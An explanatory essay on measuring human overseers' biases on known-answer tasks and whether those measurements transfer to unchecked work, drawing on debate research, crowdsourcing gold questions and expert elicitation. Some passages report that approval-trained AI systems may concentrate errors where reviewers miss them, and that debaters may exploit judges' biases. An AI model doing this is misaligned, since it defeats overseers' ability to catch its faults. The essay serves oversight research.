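# Calibrating human overseers on known-answer tasks before trusting their judgments elsewhere

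## What it means to carry a measured bias to unchecked work

AI developers depend on people to judge what their systems produce. Raters compare answers, and developers use their preferences to train the next version of a model. Engineers read an AI agent's code before running it, and researchers read its analysis before relying on it. An overseer is anyone whose judgment of an AI system's output is used to train, correct or approve it. Overseers make mistakes, and some of their mistakes are systematic. A rater may consistently favour long answers, for example, or approve confident ones too easily.

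An organisation can measure an overseer's bias with known-answer tasks, whose right answers it knows and the overseer does not. Calibrating an overseer means measuring their errors in this way and then using the result to select, weight or correct their judgments. But the organisation wants those judgments on other work, the target task, where it has no answers to check them against, so it cannot see directly whether the overseer makes the same errors there. Transfer is the degree to which an error or skill measured on one task predicts the same person's error or skill on another.

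The gap matters because human judgment enters every stage of making AI systems behave as people want, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They count biased judgment and the limits of human expertise among the main bottlenecks.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have answers that experts can verify and agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper's concern is the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In physics, later experiments corrected a widespread belief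 in the luminiferous aether, but a wrong judgment that an AI system is safe may come to light only after its developers have deployed it.

### Irving and Askell's question

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) raises the problem of transfer while discussing a proposal called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The systems train to win, and the hope is that honesty is the winning strategy because judges can follow and check arguments they could never have devised. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge well unaided.

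Whether the hope is sound depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspect that debate removes the biases of judges above some threshold of ability, while debaters learn to exploit the biases of judges below it. They offer this only as an intuition and say the threshold could vary widely between questions. So they ask whether we can tell good judges from bad ones, and whether judge ability generalises across domains.

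They think trust in debate depends on whether a judge's ability carries over from one domain to another. Developers want debate for questions that have no other source of truth, since they would train directly on such a source if they had one. But without one, they cannot measure whether a debate reached the right answer. Experiments therefore have to begin in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, which are not the domains where the judge will eventually be used. If ability in one domain does not carry over to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to new questions argued by highly capable AI systems.

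Experiments can test whether a judge's measured bias carries over from one checkable domain to another. A failure to carry over would be strong evidence against trusting the judge in an uncheckable domain, but a success would be weaker evidence for trust, because both tested domains have answers that somebody could look up.

Irving and Askell also separate judge ability from knowledge. They note that expertise often fails to generalise, but the ability to evaluate arguments might. A chemist who knows no contract law may still notice that one side has dodged a question. This is a conjecture, and one of their own informal trials suggests that the two are hard to separate. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they didn't know about it. The judge may have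 weighed the arguments well but lacked a fact. In another debate, where judges could ask questions throughout, every judge identified the honest side. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but they suggest that a score for "judging ability" may reflect a good deal of subject knowledge.

### Bias, scatter and confidence

Bias is error in the same direction across many judgments. Suppose ten reports each deserve a mark of 6. An overseer who gives every report a 7 or an 8 is biased. If another overseer's marks run 4, 8, 5, 7 and so on but average 6, the error is random, which is also called scatter.

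Measuring overseers' bias requires an answer key, but measuring the scatter in their judgments does not. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgment to target shooting. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is invisible, a visitor can see how widely the holes are spread but not whether the whole cluster is off-centre. An organisation can likewise measure scatter on unchecked work by showing the same output to several overseers, or to one overseer twice. Known-answer tasks are hard to do without because agreement among overseers is no evidence against a bias they share, and averaging their verdicts leaves that bias in place.

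If overseers state their confidence, two more quantities can be measured. Confidence calibration, which is different from calibrating an overseer, is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. An overseer who claims 90% confidence on each of a hundred verdicts and gets seventy right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

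An overseer can have good calibration without good resolution, or the reverse. An overseer who says "70% sure" every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because the stated confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts to doubt. Suppose another overseer is also right 70% of the time, but says 95% on every right verdict and 85% on every wrong one. This overseer is badly overconfident but still extremely useful, since a supervisor could send all the 85% verdicts to a second reader.

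Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of ways to measure people's insight into their own accuracy, that the same person will appear to have better resolution on an easy task than on a hard one. In the extreme case, someone who is guessing gets some answers right by chance and can't tell which ones, however good their self-knowledge. If the known-answer tasks are easier than the target task, a resolution score will therefore overstate the overseer's resolution on the target task, even when nothing about the person has changed. Fleming and Lau recommend measuring resolution relative to performance on the task, which removes part of the problem where the experimenter can measure that performance, but the experimenter can't measure it on a target task.

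### Choosing, weighting and correcting

An organisation can put a known-answer score to three uses, and they make different demands on transfer.

Choosing overseers depends the least on how well results carry over from the known-answer tasks to the target task. As long as the ranking of people stays roughly the same, picking the top performers helps, even if everybody does much worse on the target task. Irving and Askell make a similar point about methods: a finding that one form of debate beats another may still hold for advanced AI systems even if a finding that the better form works 90% of the time does not.

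Weighting overseers' judgments requires more information than ranking the overseers, because the weights depend on how far apart the overseers are as well as their order. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda raises the possibility of giving less weight to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and three overseers judge them independently, each erring as often on good outputs as on faulty ones. On known-answer tasks, overseer A errs 10% of the time, and B and C err 30% each. When A approves an output that B and C reject, the odds favour A by 81 to 49, so a sensible weighting lets A outvote the other two. Now suppose that on the target task A errs 25% of the time, and B and C 35% each. A is still the best of the three, but the odds now favour B and C by about 106 to 92. Weights set on the known-answer tasks would still let A outvote them, producing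 the wrong decision even though the ranking carried over.

Correcting verdicts is the most demanding use of a measured bias, because it needs the error rates themselves to carry over. Suppose instead that A's error rate on the target task is 25% and that of B and C is 40%. When B and C both disagree with A, the odds favour A by 12 to 9, so the old weights still give the right decision. But anyone who adjusted A's verdicts on the assumption of a 10% error rate would be far off.

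### The correction formula

For yes-or-no verdicts, the correction needs two numbers from the known-answer tasks. One is s, the share of good outputs that the overseer approves. The other is f, the false-approval rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer passes as good. If a share p of the target outputs is good, the overall approval rate a is

a = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts the good outputs that get through and the second the faulty ones. The organisation can observe a. Solving for p gives

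p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Suppose an overseer approves 90% of correct outputs (s = 0.9) and 20% of faulty ones (f = 0.2) on known-answer tasks, and approves 76% of the target outputs (a = 0.76). Then the share of target outputs that are correct is p = (a − f) / (s − f) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. The faulty share of the approved outputs is (1 − p)·f / a = 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%. If the false-approval rate on the target task is really 0.5, with s unchanged, the same approval rate gives p = 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65, and about 23% of the approved outputs are faulty.

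| Of 1,000 target outputs | If f = 0.2 | If f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 650 |
| Good and approved | 720 | 585 |
| Faulty | 200 | 350 |
| Faulty and approved | 40 | 175 |
| All approvals | 760 | 760 |
| Faulty share of approvals | 5% | 23% |

The organisation sees only the row of 760s, which is identical in both columns. A larger set of known-answer tasks would not help it tell which column applies. With a hundred faulty outputs in the test, an observed f of 0.2 is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. More items would narrow that range, but only for f on known-answer tasks, which may differ from f on unchecked work. An approval rate below f or above s would indicate a mismatch, because the calculated p would fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but most mismatches can't be detected this way.

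In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers. They state that the chance of each verdict, given the true quality of the output, must be the same on the known-answer items and the target items, though the share of good outputs may differ.

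Suppose an overseer approves 90% of sound outputs (s = 0.9) and 20% of faulty ones (f = 0.2). If half the known-answer outputs are faulty, 18% of the outputs the overseer approves will be faulty. On a target task where only a fifth of outputs are faulty, the same overseer, judging in the same way, will approve a set in which 5% are faulty. So s and f, rather than the 18%, are the numbers to carry over to the target task. Lee and colleagues can estimate s and f for their AI judges because they treat human verdicts as the truth. When a human overseer judges a target task, nobody is available to supply the true verdicts for comparison.

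### Why the error rates may move

In medicine, the assumption that s and f stay fixed has a long and often discouraging record. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test's error rates depend on who takes it. Most errors fall on borderline cases, so a test looks more accurate in a group with few such cases. A pregnancy test would look very accurate in an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either well into pregnancy or a companion who is not pregnant.

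A hypothetical test for bacterial infection shows how measured accuracy can depend on who is tested. In a study comparing hospital patients who have the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test catches 97% of infections and clears 97% of the uninfected. In a study of the general population, it catches 72% and clears 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first study's figures and 50% on the second's. Known-answer tasks can distort overseers' measured accuracy in the same way, because an organiser who wants items with undisputed answers will tend to discard the borderline ones, on which overseers err most.

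An AI judge's s − f can change substantially depending on which model's answers it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for two AI judges on answers from two smaller models. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.40 on one model's answers and 0.52 on the other's in mathematics, and 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. When Fiedler corrected a comparison of the two models with error rates taken from only one of them, one result put the worse model ahead with high confidence. In some of his simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

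This is partly because the formula divides by s − f. When p is 0.80, an error of one percentage point in f shifts the estimate of p by about 0.3 points if s − f is 0.7, and by about 2 points if it is 0.1. Correction is therefore least reliable for the overseers who need it most, those who can barely tell good outputs from faulty ones. These judges were AIs, and people's error rates may be more or less steady than theirs.

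Researchers sometimes have to assume, without testing it, that error rates measured on checked work also hold for unchecked work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, used an AI model to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, then corrected the totals using the model's error rates on 164 checked pairs. The correction also covered pairs from two human reviewers, but none of the checked pairs were of that kind. The paper calls the transfer of the error rates "a plausible but untested assumption".

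According to the biostatistics paper *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, the assumption that a bias measured on checked cases also holds for unchecked ones is plausible when the checked cases are a random sample of the full study. An organisation cannot draw such a sample from a target task, because it would need the answers to check the cases.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) ran into the same obstacle. It proposes a form of debate that would tolerate human error as long as people are wrong on no more than a small share of questions, even if nobody knows which. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify that share when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that for some questions a team with more expertise and time can produce more accurate answers, which gives "some purchase" on the number. Otherwise,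 he said, developers would raise the tolerated share until the method stopped making progress, then lower it a little. He concedes that this second option sets the number by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

### What can differ between the two kinds of task

Whether a measured error carries over probably depends on how the known-answer tasks differ from the target task. Crowd labelling, expert elicitation, forecasting, laboratory psychology and radiology have each varied one or more of the following differences.

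- The subject may change. Answer keys are plentiful in mathematics and programming and scarce in, say, the assessment of a research plan.
- The target task may be harder. Somebody has already settled the known-answer items, which is some evidence that people can settle them.
- Faults may be more or less frequent. The formula allows for this only while s and f hold still, and an overseer who has seen no fault for a week may read less carefully than one who has just seen five.
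- Overseers may know, or guess, that they are taking a test, and try harder or grow more suspicious than usual.
- Time pressure may differ. A test with ten minutes per item reveals little about a working day with one.
- The target outputs may come from a system that has learned to win approval. Bowkis and colleagues expect such a system's mistakes to concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

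The last difference is in the questions themselves, and it is the hardest to reproduce in a test. Irving distinguishes the questions people ordinarily receive from those that trained debaters ask them, and warns that the debaters may concentrate on the small set that people get wrong. An overseer might get one unusual type of question wrong and everything else right, and that type might make up 1% of ordinary questions. If half the debaters' questions are of that type, the overseer will be wrong about half the time, even though the 1% error rate was measured accurately.

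## Crowd workers and hidden test questions

Researchers and companies that need labels for thousands of images or sentences often buy them from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Buyers rarely meet the workers and can check only a fraction of their work, so they usually hide known-answer tasks, called gold questions, among the ordinary ones and judge each worker by their answers to those.

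Crowd work offers nearly the best conditions for a worker's error rate on gold questions to carry over to other questions. A gold question can have the same subject and wording as the questions around it, and the same worker answers both within minutes. If the error rate doesn't carry over here, it is unlikely to when the subject, difficulty and setting all change.

### Writing, hiding and scoring gold questions

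According to *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), a good set of gold questions closely resembles the ordinary questions and has undisputed answers, spread evenly over the possible responses. Workers should rarely see the same gold question twice. The set should also be small, because somebody has to establish the answers and the buyer pays for labels that add nothing new. But a smaller set means more repetition, so organisers have to compromise.

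*Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination* (2022) points out that a question can't separate careful workers from poor ones if everybody gets it right or everybody gets it wrong. Questions of medium difficulty work best, but organisers often choose easy ones because an unclear gold question unfairly penalises good workers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling with AI suggestions, took its check questions for one collection of texts from items on which 13 or 14 out of 15 workers had already agreed.

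The organiser then mixes the gold questions into the work. On the platform Figure Eight, a worker by default began with a quiz of ten gold questions and then received pages of ten questions, one of them gold. Anyone who got fewer than 70% of the gold questions right lost access to the job. Researchers who hire people to judge AI outputs use similar checks. For *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), crowd workers evaluated summaries, and 5–10% of their work contained hidden questions with fixed answers.

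In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. Someone who labels 400 items would answer 20 gold questions. That is enough to catch people who click at random, but not to measure a worker's accuracy precisely. A worker who gets 16 of the 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%.

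Organisers can also use gold questions for feedback by revealing the answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers to draw boxes around every face in a photograph, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. They tried paying extra for crowded images, offering bonuses, splitting up the task, having workers improve one another's boxes, and showing workers how they had done on gold questions. Only the feedback improved quality, and its best version raised it by about 7%.

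### Error tables and item difficulty

To turn gold answers into a prediction about other work, an organiser needs a model of how people make mistakes. Dawid and Skene proposed the most popular one in 1979, for errors in clinical diagnosis. In their model, each worker has a fixed table of error rates, with one row for each true category. Suppose a worker who sorts tweets by sentiment has this table:

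| True sentiment | Worker answers "positive" | Worker answers "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 10% |
| Negative | 40% | 60% |

This worker leans towards "positive". In a batch with equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, the worker's "positive" labels are right 90 times out of 130 (69%), and the "negative" labels 60 times out of 70 (86%). The organiser should therefore trust the "negative" labels more, even though the worker is worse at recognising negative tweets. If "positive" stands for approving an output, the 90% and the 40% are s and f in the correction formula.

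Counting a worker's answers to gold questions gives the table directly. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate it without known answers. The procedure starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and computes each worker's table as if those answers were right. It then uses the tables to reweight the votes and repeats until nothing changes. Like averaging, it can't detect a mistake that most workers share.

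The model assumes that all items with the same true answer are equally hard for a given worker, so that a sarcastic complaint is no easier to misread than a plain one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing and marking exams, drops this assumption and gives every item its own difficulty. The probability of a right answer is

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

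Here θ is the worker's ability and b the item's difficulty. The number a sets how sharply the item separates strong workers from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. On yes-or-no questions with c = 0.5 and a = 1, a worker with ability 1 has a 94% chance of being right on an item of difficulty −1, 75% on one of difficulty 1 and 56% on one of difficulty 3.

If Dawid and Skene's model holds, a worker's error rate on gold questions applies to every other item in the same category. Under item response theory, the worker's ability stays the same but the error rate varies with difficulty, so the organiser also needs to know how hard the unchecked items are.

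Disagreement among workers roughly indicates how hard an item is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 crowd workers classified texts, half of them the ones AI models had agreed on most and half the ones they had agreed on least. The workers disagreed more on the texts that had divided the AI models, and also on those that had divided other human readers. An organiser can therefore find many of the hard items without an answer key, though disagreement doesn't show which way people err on them.

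Standard item response models also leave out the worker's bias. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva, 2026) uses the many-facet Rasch model, an extension that adds a term for each rater's severity.

### Seven data sets and one accuracy score

*Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2023) tested the models' assumptions on seven public data sets. Every task had two possible answers and a recorded correct answer.

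Burrell and Schoenebeck first tested the simplest assumption, common in theoretical work, that a worker has the same chance of being right on every item. They computed the absolute difference between each worker's accuracy on items in the two true categories, then took the median across workers. Some difference will appear by chance, especially for workers who labelled few items. To find out how much, they randomly reassigned the true categories among the items 999 times and recomputed the median each time.

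The real median was larger than all 999 shuffled medians in five of the data sets, and larger than at least 98% of them in the other two. So the assumption of constant accuracy fails in all seven, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Workers | Median gap in accuracy between categories | Typical gap after shuffling | Better-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show a certain kind of bird? | 39 | 0.41 | 0.06 | Item response |
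| Is the tweet positive or negative? | 83 | 0.38 | 0.10 | Item response (narrowly) |
| Is the web page relevant to the search? | 722 | 0.36 | 0.17 | Dawid–Skene |
| Is the smile genuine? | 17 | 0.24 | 0.08 | Item response |
| Does one statement imply another? | 164 | 0.14 | 0.09 | Dawid–Skene |
| Which of two events came first? | 76 | 0.09 | 0.06 | Dawid–Skene |
| Is the film-review sentence positive or negative? | 143 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Item response |

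Both the tweet and film-review tasks involve judging sentiment, but the gap is 0.38 for tweets and 0.07 for film reviews, and chance alone would produce most of the film-review gap. An organiser who measured the gap on film reviews and assumed it was the same for tweets would have greatly underestimated it. The gaps are absolute values, so two workers with the same gap may lean in opposite directions.

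A single accuracy score per worker hides all this. Suppose a worker gets 99% of one category of tweets right and 61% of the other, a gap of 0.38. If the gold questions are evenly balanced, as Checco and colleagues recommend, the worker scores 80% on them. But if nine in ten of the unchecked tweets belong to the harder category, the worker will get only about 65% of those tweets right. With the gap from the film reviews, accuracy would fall only from 80% to 77%. Each worker, like an overseer, therefore needs a separate score for each category.

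Two scores are enough only if the items within a category are about equally hard, and the evidence for this is mixed. Burrell and Schoenebeck sorted the items in each category by how many workers got them right and compared the easier half with the harder half. They also shuffled the items to see how large a difference chance would produce. In 10 of the 14 categories, the real difference was larger than in any shuffle. Some of these differences were too small to matter much in practice, but in one category of tweets the halves differed by 0.60, compared with about 0.35 after shuffling.

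They also checked which model predicted the answers better. The Dawid–Skene model did best on three data sets. A simple item response model fitted separately to each category did best on the other four, although Dawid–Skene did better on tweets by one of the two methods of comparison. The software fixed the guessing term at zero, even though pure guessing gets half of such questions right, so the comparison may have disadvantaged item response theory. An organiser can't know in advance which kind of task they have, and Burrell and Schoenebeck advise testing for it in each new domain.

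The study found few experts in the crowd. On most tasks, the best workers were only a little more accurate than the typical worker, while the worst fell further below. Choosing workers by their gold scores therefore mainly removes the worst. The bird images were the exception, because a distinct group of workers was much better than the rest.

### Stability over months of the same work

Even when the task stays the same, workers might tire or learn how little effort they can get away with. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed workers on three image-labelling jobs for three to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking those questions and answers.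 Individual workers' accuracy changed by about three percentage points.

Workers' early accuracy predicted their later accuracy well. On the question-writing job, a worker's accuracy on their first five tasks differed from their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Predicting the overall average for every worker was off by 6.9 points.

Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment to see whether workers aim for the pass mark. They hired 1,134 people to check image descriptions, hid three gold questions in every 58 and set the pass mark at either 70% or 96%. Some workers could see their score and others couldn't. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups. Workers who could see their score and had to reach 96% tended to quit rather than improve when they fell below that mark.

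This is good evidence that a worker's error rate stays stable over time, but only for people who stay on one job. The long-term figures leave out workers who left early. They also count an answer as correct when a majority of other workers accepted it, which would miss shared errors, although a hand check of 1,000 items agreed with the majority 98.2% of the time. Accuracy is also a poor measure of effort. About 7% of the people describing images drifted into stock phrases that were true of almost any picture, and these still counted as correct.

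Subjective labels may be less stable. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people learning to spot attempts at social influence, calls annotator performance "rarely stable" and cites earlier work in which people agreed less and less with their own previous labels.

Error rates can change with the material even when the question stays the same. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied people who rated disaster damage to buildings on a single scale, using images from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites. A committee later changed 25% of the original labels for crewed-aircraft images and 37% of those for satellite images. Even after an individual reviewer had corrected the labels, the committee changed 7% for drone images, 14% for crewed-aircraft images and 21% for satellite images. Only 22 of the 187 annotators worked with more than one kind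 of image, so the study can't show whether annotators who did better on one kind also did better on another.

### Predicting accuracy on a new task

Measuring transfer directly requires testing people on one task and then scoring them on another, and few experiments do this. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) used two tasks with images of cattle. In the easy task, workers looked for a balloon-like membrane near the cow, and in the hard one they judged whether one cow was mounting another. Each task had a short qualification test, and workers who passed one test went on to either that task or the other.

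| Workers selected by | Accuracy on easy task | Accuracy on hard task |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |
| Amazon's general "Masters" badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |

Workers who passed either test did better on both tasks, and those who passed the hard test did best even on the easy task. Morinaga and colleagues suspect that the tests partly measure diligence, which would help on any task. However, each tested group had only 16 to 26 people, so a few unusually good workers could account for much of the difference. Both tasks also covered the same subject. Workers with Amazon's badge, which is based on a worker's general record, had the worst results on the hard task.

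Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, tried to predict workers' accuracy in a new domain from their accuracy in earlier ones. They recruited 27 people to recognise elephants, clownfish and a type of plane, and then petunias. Another 35 people started with Peruvian lilies, red foxes and English marigolds, then moved on to Lenten roses. All the questions were yes-or-no, and workers saw the right answers to the gold questions after each batch.

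Workers' accuracy on petunias had an estimated correlation of 0.69 with their accuracy on clownfish, 0.65 with elephants and 0.50 with planes. For accuracy on Lenten roses, the estimated correlations were 0.68 with marigolds, 0.23 with Peruvian lilies and 0.10 with foxes. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the features that people must notice. Identifying marigolds and Lenten roses requires attention to petal shape, while colour is enough to identify a Peruvian lily.

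The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are imprecise. With 27 people, even an ordinary correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.83. The model that estimated these correlations also started from random positive values and adjusted them in small steps, so the estimates may partly reflect the starting values.

To test whether earlier scores helped in practice to choose workers, Sun and colleagues compared several ways of picking 7 of the 27 people and 9 of the 35.

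| Method of choosing | Accuracy of chosen workers, petunias | Accuracy of chosen workers, Lenten roses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions, same number for everybody | 0.764 | 0.956 |
| Gold questions, dropping the worse half each round | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| Dropping half each round, plus earlier domains | 0.781 | 0.950 |
| The same, plus an estimate of how fast each person learns | 0.798 | 0.961 |
| Best possible choice | 0.914 | 1.000 |

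The full method beat the same elimination procedure with gold questions alone by 3.5% and 1.8%. Using earlier domains added only 1.3% and 0.6%, and modelling how people learn added the rest. For petunias, each of the seven chosen workers answered at most 30 scored questions, so one percentage point is about two answers. For Lenten roses, the simplest use of gold questions did better than elimination with earlier domains added. Training made far more difference than selection. After ten gold questions with the answers revealed, the average accuracy of all 27 people on petunias rose from 0.55 to 0.79.

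General ability may explain some of the transfer between tasks. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a laboratory study in which cognitive tests predicted performance on eight kinds of crowd task, though with only 24 participants.

There is even less evidence about people who judge AI outputs. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers for judging machine-written summaries. Workers had to match the researchers' ratings with at most one mistake, then complete about an hour of further rating. Twelve passed, and eight of them completed a new task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement with one another was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among unscreened workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

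The screening clearly selected for something that carried over, but it may not have been correctness. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' scores and experts' scores was 0.03, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so wide that the workers could have been good judges or poor ones. An organisation that looked only at agreement would have concluded that the selection worked.

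More recent projects tend to assume that performance on test questions transfers to the real task. The expert annotators for *MENLO* (2025), which rates how native-like AI-written text is in 47 languages, qualified by scoring 80% on tests that used English examples. Passing shows that someone understood the guidelines, but not that they judge tone equally well in another language. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preferences between AI answers often have no true label. In that case, gold questions can cover only the clear cases.

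### When workers recognise the test

Workers may recognise gold questions, though the comparisons so far have assumed that they treat them like any others. Some gold questions stand out because they are so obvious. One in Hata and colleagues' experiment paired the caption "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. Others stand out because they are repeated. The set is small, so each gold question goes to many more workers than an ordinary question does, and workers who compare the questions they were given can see which ones recur.

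A worker who recognises a gold question can answer it carefully and guess at everything else. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the worker gets 95% of recognised gold questions right and half of all the others. Someone who recognises just 45% of the gold questions will score about 70% on them, enough to pass on Figure Eight's default settings, even though their ordinary labels are worthless. The score accurately measures how the worker does on gold questions, but not on the rest, because the worker no longer treats the two alike.

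Checco and colleagues used the records of real labelling jobs to simulate workers who pooled information to identify the gold questions and put effort only into those. When gold questions were scarce or few workers labelled each ordinary item, the simulated workers finished in about a fifth of the usual time and still scored above 70% on the gold questions.

Real workers behaved better in a live test, in which 244 people decided whether clothing reviews mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some of them had a tool that marked every gold question. Those with the tool spent more time on the marked questions but did not neglect the rest. After the first three pages, they got 92% of the unmarked questions right, compared with 64% for people without the tool. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing which questions were tests made the work less stressful. However, the researchers had supplied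 the tool, so these workers knew that somebody was studying them.

The group without the tool got 82% of the gold questions right but only 66% of the others, although the gold questions had been harder in a pilot run. The reason is unclear, but an organiser relying on the gold score would have overestimated the group's accuracy on the other questions by 16 percentage points.

Organisers can make gold questions harder to recognise, but doing so takes money or effort. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of one labelling job. Software can generate a fresh gold question for each worker, but the generator needs careful design, and for many tasks there is no simple way to produce realistic questions whose answers are known for certain. Keeping the same workers for longer reduces the number of repeats. Showing the least-used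 gold questions first made almost no difference in the simulations.

Another approach is to look for signs that a worker treats gold questions and ordinary questions differently. Organisers can compare the time spent on each, but this also flags honest people who work fast or who slow down when they suspect a test, and a dishonest worker can evade it by leaving the page open. Organisers can also compare a worker's gold score with how often the worker agrees with others on ordinary questions. Unlike the gold score alone, this comparison directly uses answers to the ordinary questions. It exposes people who guess at random, but not a group that has agreed to give the same wrong answer.

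## Experts scored on questions from their own field

Gold questions work for image labels because somebody can look at the image and determine the answer. Governments and companies also need estimates that nobody can check, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea or how often a new engineering system will fail. They often ask a panel of experts, who disagree. Expert elicitation means collecting these judgments in a structured way and combining them.

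In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the classical model, which became the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. Experts answer the questions of interest, which are the target task, and seed questions from the same field. The analyst running the study knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. The better an expert does on the seed questions, the more that expert's answers to the questions of interest count.

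The classical model chooses and weights experts but never adjusts their answers. Cooke originally called its main score "calibration". In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) prefer "statistical accuracy" because engineers took "calibration" to mean that analysts would adjust the experts' answers, as they would adjust an instrument.

*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists among the model's main assumptions that experts' performance on the seed questions predicts their performance on the questions of interest.

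### Choosing seed questions

A panel of 48 experts on food-borne illness had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. Few would remember that figure, but they could reason towards it and say how unsure they were, as they would have to for the questions of interest.

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask for predictions within the same field. Suppose a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. The analyst could ask about the share in 2015–2018 if the only source for it is a report due out in December. Sometimes the field has no data. When a parasite was new to one species of oyster, analysts instead asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the same species.

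Hanea and Nane also want seed questions in exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because they see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to carry over to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts estimated both single quantities and how strongly those quantities depended on one another. Experts who did better on one task tended to do worse on the other, even though both tasks covered the same subject.

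The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a panel with up to 35 questions of interest.

### How the scores work

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one (the median) and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

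The statistical accuracy score compares these probabilities with how often the truth fell in each interval. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates

T = 2N · Σ o·ln(o / g)

where o is the observed share of truths in an interval, g is the probability the expert gave it, and the sum runs over the four intervals. T is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. The score is a p-value: the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would get a T at least this large through bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only approximate for ten questions. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch.

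This score measures confidence calibration. It does not measure how close the median is to the truth, so someone with poor estimates can score well by giving suitably wide intervals. The information score therefore favours experts who commit themselves. For each question, it is

Σ g·ln(g / r)

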